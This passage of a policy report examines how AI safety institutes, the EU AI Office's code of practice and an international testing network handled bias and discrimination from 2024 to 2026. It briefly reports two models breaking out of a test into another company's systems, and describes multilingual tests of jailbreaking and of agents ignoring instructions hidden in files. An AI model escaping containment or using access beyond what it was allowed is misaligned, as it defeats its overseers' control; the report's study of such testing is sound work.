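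The revision took more than a year. In March 2026, RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide from a vendor of risk management materials, noted that Measure 2.11 was still in the framework. It advised companies to keep testing for bias because financial regulators still cared about discriminatory outcomes. By June, NIST's website said that version 1.0 was under revision.

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions. Readers concerned with discrimination can compare its list of characteristics and its tasks under "measure" with those in the old version.

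Rights groups can comment on the draft as they did on the first framework, but they are less likely to persuade NIST. In 2023 the agency could accept a good argument for stronger language on inclusion, whereas adding the word "inclusion" now would go against the president's plan. Commenters have a better chance if they propose measuring error rates for different groups, because they can request that test without using the words the White House wants removed.

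### The case for a narrow mandate

The practical argument for a narrower mandate is that an institute with few staff may learn too little about any harm if it tries to study all of them. In February 2024 the British institute had about two dozen researchers. Few specialists can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen, and AI companies and security agencies compete for many of them. Kyle told Onwurah that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for eighteen months.

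This argument is stronger in the United States, where the institute's budget is around $10 million, than in Britain, whose institute now describes itself as the world's largest government team of its kind. Experts are also less interchangeable than the argument implies. Singapore, for example, recruited linguists, sociologists and scholars of culture to test for cultural bias. Hiring a sociologist to test for caste bias does not take a microbiologist away from work on pathogens, although both salaries come from the same budget.

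A better argument for narrowing the mandates is that the state should do what nobody else can. Testing whether a model helps people make or use weapons may require secret information about what attackers already know. A charity cannot lawfully produce images of child abuse to test a model's safeguards. A university, by contrast, can test a public chatbot for stereotypes with an ordinary account. Another reason to divide the work is that much unfairness arises when AI is used, so an institute built only to test models will miss it however wide its mandate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) distinguishes this narrow kind of evaluation, which covers the model and its outputs, from a broad kind that includes its effects on people and society in use. In April 2026 the British minister Kanishka Narayan made a similar argument, answering that nearly all AI should be regulated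 where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament.

But a division of labour works only if another body takes on the work the institutes give up. Kyle pointed to a challenge programme and to assurance work that, as he described them, did not involve testing advanced models. The American institute pointed to a framework that the White House then told NIST to rewrite. Regulators that oversee how AI is used have legal powers, but they see a model only after a bank or an employer has built something on it. They may not be able to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the bank's own data.

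Advocates of a narrow mandate can also argue that it protects an institute from political fights. Most people agree that a model should not help to make nerve gas, but they may disagree about whether an image generator asked for a hundred pictures of surgeons should show women in half of them or match the actual share of women in the profession. Any pass mark favours one view, and the next government may prefer the other. Kyle's remark about "deciding what counts as bias" suggests that he wanted to keep the British institute out of such disputes, and Carson attributed the American institute's survival to bipartisan support.

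Smith replies that bias is first a scientific matter and only then an ideological one. Some cases support this. If a speech system misunderstands Scottish speakers twice as often as speakers from London, a tester can report the error rates without relying on a theory of social justice. An institute could measure such gaps and let Parliament or a regulator decide which are unacceptable, just as it already measures dangerous capabilities without deciding whether a company may release the model.

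An institute with a security mandate can still be drawn into politics. The Department of Commerce made opposition to foreign regulation part of the American institute's job. The institute had left bias out of its misuse guidance in 2024, under Biden, but it was still renamed a year later. Its security work may have helped it avoid closure, but nobody can tell how it would have fared with a broader programme.

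### The case for a wide mandate

Supporters of a wide mandate start with harms that are already happening. The Independent reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute had pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and had warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. A government that wants hospitals and councils to adopt AI has its own reasons to avoid another scandal.

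These examples support changing the institute's mandate less strongly than they seem to. In the best-known Dutch case, the tax authority used a system to score childcare benefit claims by risk. The system was not an advanced general-purpose model, so an institute focused on frontier AI might never have examined it, even under the British mandate of 2023. Such cases have since become more relevant to the institute's work, because organisations now use general-purpose models for jobs once done by simple scoring software. When the British government pilots such a model for its own officials, a flaw in the model can directly affect a benefit claimant.

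The argument from access is harder to answer. If the institute finds a bias before a model's release, the company can correct it once, before thousands of products inherit it. No charity or equality regulator had comparable access to unreleased models in 2025. Leaving bias out of the institute's work therefore meant that nobody in government would look for it before release, when it is easiest to correct.

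Companies give early access voluntarily, though, and might give less of it to an institute that also published embarrassing findings about discrimination. Many bias tests do not need early access. Singapore's testers found more than a thousand biased answers in short chats with models that were already public. Early access matters most for correcting a model before release. Companies' data on how their models are used, which the British founding paper mentioned in 2023, would be more valuable for finding out how the models affect people after release.

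A wide mandate does not guarantee much in practice. The British institute had one for fifteen months, during which it produced a case study on bias and formed most of its partnerships on security. The criminal misuse team got a firmer start, with a named subject, a partner ministry with its own powers, and dedicated staff. A similar team for discrimination could pair the institute with the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law in Britain. The institute would contribute its access and testers, and the commission its legal powers and knowledge of the complaints people make. The team would need new funding, and companies would have to agree to tests they are free to refuse.

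## The European AI Office and the drafting of its code of practice, 2024 to 2026

The European AI Office employs specialists who examine advanced models, and it has legal powers over the companies that build them. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and takes its tasks from the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. To remove fundamental rights from the Office's mandate, the Commission would have to persuade the European Parliament and the member states to amend the Act.

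The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "systemic risks" but defines these only in general terms. The Commission had outside experts draw up a list of them as part of a code of practice, and companies and rights groups argued for months over what belonged on it.

### A testing body with legal powers

One of the Act's stated purposes is a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include non-discrimination. The heaviest duties fall on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 55, which the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes, requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took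 more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

The legal definition of a systemic risk appears in Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition of the final code by one of its drafters. A risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
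- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

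The Office is short of staff to use these powers. When the code came out in July 2025, the nine experts who had written its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 across the teams implementing the Act. They recommended copying the British institute, which had used headhunters, faster recruitment and pay well above normal government rates to hire from leading AI companies. A year later, days before enforcement began, the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

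### How the drafting worked

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office published a call for model developers and other "interested and eligible" parties to join an online-only plenary, according to the European Commission (2024). They had to register by 25 August, during the summer holidays, whereas anyone could email comments on NIST's drafts. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September. The European Commission (2024) listed model developers, companies that build on their models, other industry, civil society, academia and independent experts among the attendees.

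The number of organisations was smaller, at nearly 400 according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl. About 350 of these organisations were not model developers. They included rights groups, academics, small companies and business associations.

Thirteen independent experts, whom the Commission had appointed, wrote the text. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical safeguards, and company governance. Yoshua Bengio, who was also leading the international scientific report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Participants could join any group and comment at its meetings or within a short period afterwards. The text went through four versions:

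1. The experts published the first draft on 14 November 2024. They had nearly 430 submissions to a public consultation to draw on, and had also held a workshop for model developers, according to the European Commission (2024). Participants had two weeks to respond.
2. The second draft followed on 19 December. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts warned that feedback they had accepted might still not survive into the final code.
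3. The third draft came out in March 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all developers of general-purpose models and 16 more for those whose models carried systemic risk. Participants could comment until 30 March.
4. The Commission received the final code on 10 July, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

Signing the code is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it is complying with the Act. Developers that don't sign must show this by other means. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code.

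This was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, since the experts decided what to keep. But they explained their decisions better than NIST did when it revised its misuse guidance. The third draft included summaries of the changes since the second, and the experts answered common questions in writing, so a rights group could at least see roughly where it had lost an argument.

### Separate workshops for developers

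The Commission also invited model developers to separate workshops with the working group chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the invitation list. Other participants could not attend, and the organisation's sources said they never received the promised minutes.

Civil society mostly took part in large online meetings. Participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, a polling tool, and voted for their favourites. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions, though sources claimed it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression organisation, said they could only react to speakers with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers'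 Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and later looked them up to find allies.

Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop, but they got one only after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Many of these organisations had one or two people following the whole process, and drafts arrived late and with short deadlines. A dedicated workshop in November would have given them a chance to affect the code's structure.

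The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), which lists "Provider Workshops" alongside the working groups and so shows that developers had an additional channel.

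There is a reasonable case for giving developers direct access. The experts were writing rules for a handful of companies whose testing methods were mostly secret, and they needed to know what was feasible. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", which was true of the number of participants. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, described the arrangement as a possible compromise in which the Commission included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave developers direct access in return. None of this explains why the minutes stayed private or why civil society had to wait until the end for its workshop.

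The companies could also refuse to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened to do so unless it changed significantly, and one civil society representative said the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. Rights groups could only threaten to leave the drafting process. Reporters Without Borders did leave, in protest against "the exorbitant weight of industry", according to De La Feld (2025) in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them.

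Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and some of its sources were anonymous. But its account of the meetings is detailed, and the separate workshops are on the public record. Tech Policy Press's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that a few leading American companies had privileged access near the end of the drafting.

The two campaign groups made a further complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about the consultancies that supported the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working for the AI Office. The consultants prepared meetings and, according to sources, reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaign groups that such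 ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The outcome of the complaint is unclear.

### Where discrimination ended up

The clearest way to judge outsiders' influence is to follow one subject through the four versions.

| Version | Place of discrimination | What a developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed systemic risks, as "large-scale illegal discrimination" | Treat it as a systemic risk |
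| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the main list, with a weaker second list for other risks to fundamental rights | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of risks "for potential consideration" | Assess it only under certain conditions |
| Final code, July 2025 | An example of a possible risk, but not one of the four that every signatory must assess | Consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

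The other five risks in the first draft were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, and large-scale persuasion and manipulation. Rights groups were still dissatisfied, and CDT (2024) complained that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented, present risks to fundamental rights.

The second draft introduced a category of "additional risks". MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* states that signatories had to consider these when looking for further systemic risks, but van der Geest regarded them as optional in practice. Companies that did not want to assess a risk could lobby to have it moved to the new category. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for the experts to move illegal discrimination there.

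In the third draft, the experts narrowed the requirement so that a developer had to examine discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* pointed out that the same list of optional risks included privacy, freedom of expression and public health.

The timing suggests that the companies' lobbying worked, but the experts also had a legal reason for the change. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Only a very capable model can help someone design a pathogen, whereas even a small, outdated one can discriminate. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected to this narrow reading and cited Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act that gives harmful bias and discrimination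 as examples of systemic risk. The Act's definition also mentions the models' reach, and a bias in one model that thousands of employers use could do more harm than the same bias in a program that one employer uses.

In a joint letter to the Commission, civil society organisations objected that the draft covered fundamental rights "only on an informational basis", according to CDT (2025), and gave developers no indication of where to start investigating. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) also contrasts the draft with the international scientific report, which treats risks to fundamental rights as part of what general-purpose AI can do. The signatories opposed leaving the assessment of these risks to the companies that build products on the models.

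Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, some of whom had negotiated the Act, also protested to the commissioner responsible. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argued that a code of practice should not "reinterpret and narrow down a legal text" that legislators had agreed.

#### The final wording

The final code is a compromise. Every signatory must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For everything else, a developer goes through a sequence of steps:

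1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose. The list must draw on five broad types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, and non-discrimination is among the examples.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. "Discriminatory bias" is one of the sources it has to consider.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic. It must then develop scenarios for these, run evaluations, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

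Suppose a new model, when asked to shortlist job applicants, marks down people with Roma surnames. The developer must include discrimination in its initial list of risks. But if an older, weaker model does the same, the developer can conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and stop considering it. It could not stop at that point if the risk were a cyberattack.

This is still more than the third draft offered, since a developer can no longer leave discrimination off its initial list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) likewise says that signatories are expected to compile this list. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, said that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights but that developers had obtained "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI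 code of practice*. The legislators' pressure probably had more influence than the civil society letter, because the Commission depends on the Parliament to pass its laws. But the two groups asked for much the same thing, so their effects are hard to separate.

The code has other provisions that could help people whom a model treats unfairly. Developers must record the key decisions in their risk assessments, so the Office can ask why a developer dismissed discrimination. If a model leads to a serious incident in which someone breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights, the developer must report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, and must identify the victim or affected group. Developers must also consider information on risks from the Office, the scientific panel, or an initiative the Office endorses, such as the Network. A rights group that convinced the Office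 could therefore get every signatory to consider discrimination again without reopening the code.

The code gives copyright holders firmer commitments than it gives people who report serious incidents. Developers commit to name a contact person for copyright holders, accept their complaints electronically and act on those complaints within a reasonable time. For serious incidents, the corresponding commitment is to make it easier for users and others to report what happened, with no promise of a response. In the introductory part of the safety chapter, signatories recognise the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but this does not commit them to inviting anyone.

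### The forum, the panel and the complaint tools

The code's drafting was temporary, but the Act also provides for permanent channels. All of them existed by August 2026.

| Channel | Who may use it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory forum | 174 members selected from applicants, plus five permanent members | Began meeting in June |
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | In office since June |
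| Public complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Open since August |
| Complaint channel for companies that build on a model | Those companies | Open since August |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a developer | Open since August |

The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the forum is the only body under the Act in which civil society has a guaranteed advisory role. ECNL, a non-profit that works on civic freedoms and has a seat on the forum, wanted it set up much earlier. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, so the forum could not advise on the guidelines for high-risk AI or the amendments to the Act that officials were preparing in early 2026. In April more than 35 civil society organisations and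 researchers urged the AI Office to speed up the process.

The Commission appointed the forum's members on 1 June for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026) reported before the first meeting on 19 June that more than 700 had applied. FRA is a permanent member, along with the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies. The British and American institutes have no equivalent permanent seat for fundamental rights.

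artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the Act calls for a balance between industry, start-ups, small companies, civil society and academia. ECNL counted 36 members registered as non-profits, about a fifth of those selected, and feared that business interests might dominate. In July the forum still had no rules of procedure or co-chairs. These matter in a body of 179 members because they determine who puts an item on the agenda and whether a minority can publish its own opinion. It is unclear whether the forum has given the Office any advice that changed a decision. Meanwhile, companies that signed the code have a Signatory Taskforce, which devoted part of its fourth meeting to the safety chapter, according to the European Commission.

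The scientific panel focuses on general-purpose AI. Its members have experience in advanced AI, engineering, auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society. Someone harmed by an AI system has no direct way to join the panel, but a member who studies discrimination could speak to the Office about it with some authority.

The complaint tool is the most open of these channels. Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone can report a suspected breach within the Office's exclusive jurisdiction, without technical expertise or an invitation. That jurisdiction covers developers of general-purpose models, so someone denied a loan by a bank's software would usually have to complain to a national authority instead. Complainants also have little information to draw on. Developers give the Office their full risk reports, but they publish a summary only when this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic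 risk.

Complaints about the Commission can go to the European Ombudsman. On 19 February 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into a possible conflict between the Act and the code after a member of the European Parliament complained, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy they use to develop a model, but the code allegedly allows exceptions. She asked the Commission for a clearer explanation, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She can't overturn the code, but she can make the Commission explain it, and a rights group could ask her to examine the code's treatment of discrimination in the same way.

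### Enforcement begins while other rules slip

On 24 August 2026, within weeks of gaining its powers, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, described the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. For models already on the market before August 2025, the Office cannot enforce the rules until August 2027.

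Security incidents have shaped enforcement so far. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier, asked about the incidents on 11 September, told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still facing criticism in October over the pace and resources of enforcement. With so few evaluators, the Office will probably examine the four specified risks first, and a developer's decision to set discrimination aside may go unchecked for some time.

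The Act has other rules for that purpose. AI systems in high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, will have to meet stricter requirements. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital laws. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) describes the plan as a threat to privacy and AI rules that had served as global benchmarks, and says powerful corporations supported it.

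The resulting amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The joint letter had objected to leaving discrimination to the companies that build such systems, and those companies now have until the end of 2027 before the requirements apply to them. National enforcement may take longer still, since by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, although they were due to do so in August 2025.

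The Omnibus strengthened the Act in one respect, by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. In the first draft of the code, the experts had asked how to deal with such images, but in the final version they mentioned them only as examples of possible risks. The legislators' ban applies to developers whether or not they sign the code.

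## The international network, the summits and the United Nations, 2024 to 2026

The European AI Office also represents the EU in the Network, where ten institutes and government offices compare testing methods. The Network has no power over companies. Its influence comes from agreeing how to test a model, so its choice of languages, harms and testers matters to people far outside its member countries.

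### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the second AI summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the EU and ten countries as signatories: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network first met six months later, in San Francisco. Germany and Italy did not become members in their own right, but Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, did. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not a high-income country. The membership was unchanged in July 2026.

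The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Under inclusion, the founders planned to "actively engage countries, partners, and stakeholders in all regions of the world" by sharing information and technical tools, which they hoped would help more people take part in the science of AI safety. The statement does not offer those people a say in what the Network would study, and it qualifies all four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

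The American institute was the Network's first chair. According to NIST, members left the details of governance and the frequency of meetings for discussion in San Francisco. It is unclear what rules they adopted for voting or admitting new members, but their later publications describe points of "consensus", so in practice the Network seems to proceed by agreement. Britain became Network Coordinator in December 2025. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the coordinator's task for 2026 as turning the members' discussions into more detailed guidance.

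No organisation outside government is a member of the network. Some have attended meetings as guests, but the guest list has varied. Civil society experts joined the first meeting in San Francisco. For the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) mentions only industry and "other technical organizations". Civil society organisations attended again in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This channel is informal, and no rule entitles an outside organisation to attend.

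Foundations had another way in. Of the $11 million that governments and funders announced at the launch for research on synthetic content, more than a third came from outside government:

- $3 million from the Knight Foundation
- $1 million from the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies support together
- $250,000 from the Omidyar Network

This money was to support a research agenda that the members had already written. The agenda covered sexual images made without consent and asked for work by social scientists as well as engineers, so it was relevant to people whom AI had already harmed, but the members had chosen its questions.

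### A new name and a narrower purpose

In San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents this as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes it as a change of both name and mandate.

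The network's stated purpose became narrower. In 2024 its members wanted to understand AI's risks, reduce harm and spread the benefits to countries "at all stages of development". In the 2025 announcement, the purpose was to build shared approaches to measuring what advanced AI can do, and inclusion was no longer a separate priority. The British minister Kanishka Narayan connected this work on measurement to trust, which the government considered vital to the adoption of AI.

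In February 2026 the network's members published eight points of agreement. One was that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. Another was that people without specialist knowledge should be able to understand the main findings, although the members gave policymakers as the example.

The members could not agree on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an explicit theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. Outsiders have a stake in this because a tenants' group, for example, can dispute a written account of how tenants might be harmed but can do little with a model's score on a reasoning test.

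The members also had different reasons for taking part. NIST said the American institute participates to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A purely technical purpose may have made it easier for the US government to stay in a group with the EU, which has written fundamental rights into its AI law.

The first practical product of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators. It covers software-graded tests, mostly of capability, and explains how to choose a test, run it and look for errors. It leaves out red-teaming, the interpretation of results, and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many tests for discrimination measure propensity, such as whether a model tends to rate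 the same application lower when the applicant's name changes.

The guide uses hiring as an example, but from the employer's side. It says a company might want software that misses few strong candidates or software that filters out weak ones, depending on its business aims. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. The Network may cover the omitted kinds of test later, but its next topic is AI agents.

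### Three joint tests

By July 2025 the network's members had run three joint tests. The main purpose was to try out testing methods, so the results are only an indication of how safe the models were.

| | First, November 2024 | Second, February 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general academic knowledge | Safeguards against five kinds of harmful request; cybersecurity | AI agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information; cybersecurity |
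| Models in the language tests | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Main result by language | Best in English, much worse in Yoruba and Swahili | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English | No consistent pattern |

The first test showed why countries need to compare methods. The British, American and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems, but Singapore's score was 89.9% while the other two were around 95%. The three teams compared their code and found they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) also reported that the American institute had run the language test alone, with worked examples in English for every question. Members who discussed the results suggested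 that working with native speakers would make such tests more balanced.

They did so in the second test. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

1. The institutes took existing sets of questions about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).
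2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations.
3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models, and a third model graded the answers.
4. People at the institutes graded the answers again in their own languages.

On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

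The graders' notes are more informative than the averages. When asked about denying girls an education, one model firmly condemned the idea in English but disagreed only gently in Farsi, saying that girls could benefit from education. The Farsi answer was acceptable under the guidelines, but the evaluator warned that such answers could reinforce sexism. In another case, a model refused to disclose defence secrets but, in Farsi only, recommended sending such information through a messaging app popular with Farsi speakers, a recommendation the grading model missed.

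The grading model also treated two versions of one request differently. It accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, in which the hero had an Afghan name, for endorsing illegal weapons. This single case does not show whether the language or the name mattered, because both changed. Still, a test of safeguards can reveal unequal treatment that nobody set out to measure.

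The third test concerned agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools such as email and banking. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task, ignored harmful instructions hidden in a file, or completed an innocent task safely. One model passed about 46% of the time on average and the other about 23%. The stronger model did better in English than in other languages, but the weaker one did not.

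These figures understate how safely the agents behaved, because an agent also failed if it could not complete an innocent task, which happened in roughly 30% of such tasks in English. Some of the translated tools also did not work properly. The grading results are more useful. One grading model disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The models therefore substituted least well for human graders in languages where the institutes had few people to check them. The Network's 2026 guide tells evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample, which requires finding people who speak the language.

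### Whether speakers of the languages shaped the tests

Native speakers helped translate, check and grade, and their comments led to changes in the grading categories. But most of them worked for the institutes or their partners, and most of the questions came from existing tests in English. A Telugu speaker who took part could report that a translation made no sense, but Telugu speakers in general had no opportunity to say which harms worried them.

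The pool of speakers was also small. Canada's institute was responsible for Farsi, and one person evaluated all the Farsi answers. That evaluator recommended that more people cross-check the results in future, including speakers of Dari and Tajik, the forms of the language used in Afghanistan and Tajikistan. The Canadian institute also handled Cantonese, translating the prompts for Hong Kong but judging the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, one question about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer worked as a test, because Eliot's copyright had already expired under Canadian law.

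The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists five outside bodies whose expertise Australia used. They are research institutes and specialist companies, such as the Gradient Institute and Mileva Security Labs. None is a migrant association or disability group, although such groups could have tested how a model responds to the people they represent.

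Kenya did the most to shape the content. For the third test, it wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the agents would need. A country could therefore draw directly on its own experience of fraud in the test. However, officials and specialists wrote the tasks, and it is unclear whether they consulted people who had lost money to such schemes.

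Korea AISI's notes on the joint tests list harmfulness and bias, along with multilingual and multicultural testing, among the candidate topics for the third test. The members chose fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity instead. They may have had practical reasons, since ready-made tests for agents were scarce and personal assistants that handle private data were already in use. There is no published explanation for passing over bias, so a rights group could not have challenged their reasons.

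### What the summits promised and who attended

The Network's members also meet at the AI summits, where governments make their broadest promises about inclusion. Eleven governments and organisations endorsed these promises in Seoul, and 88 did in New Delhi, but people outside government gained less power over the texts than one might expect from the promises.

| Summit | Promise on inclusion | Who endorsed it | Who took part |
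|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Narrow digital divides "between and within countries"; include many stakeholders | 10 countries and the EU | 28 countries and the EU, with companies and invited experts |
| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | 61 countries and regional blocs | People from over 100 countries, including civil society |
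| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spread access to AI's benefits and resources | 88 countries and international organisations at publication | Governments, companies, civil society and the public |

In a declaration published by the UK government, the leaders in Seoul called for AI that would protect human rights and narrow divides. Computer Weekly reported that they also committed to "actively" including a wide range of stakeholders, six months after unions and rights groups had criticised their exclusion from Bletchley Park. The Australian Government counted 28 participating countries besides the EU, of which only ten signed the declaration.

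#### Paris

France involved far more people. Two public consultations before the summit received over 11,000 contributions from citizens around the world, according to Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*. Their two institutions helped to organise the consultations. Nearly 300 academics, activists and other specialists attended a symposium on participation in AI alongside the summit. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists civil society among the participants in the summit itself.

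Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro compare civil society's position with that of the Third Estate in 1789, which represented at least 97% of the French population but had one vote out of three. Civil society had even less power at the summit, where it had no vote. Governments decided whether to sign, and it is unclear whether any of the 11,000 contributions changed the wording.

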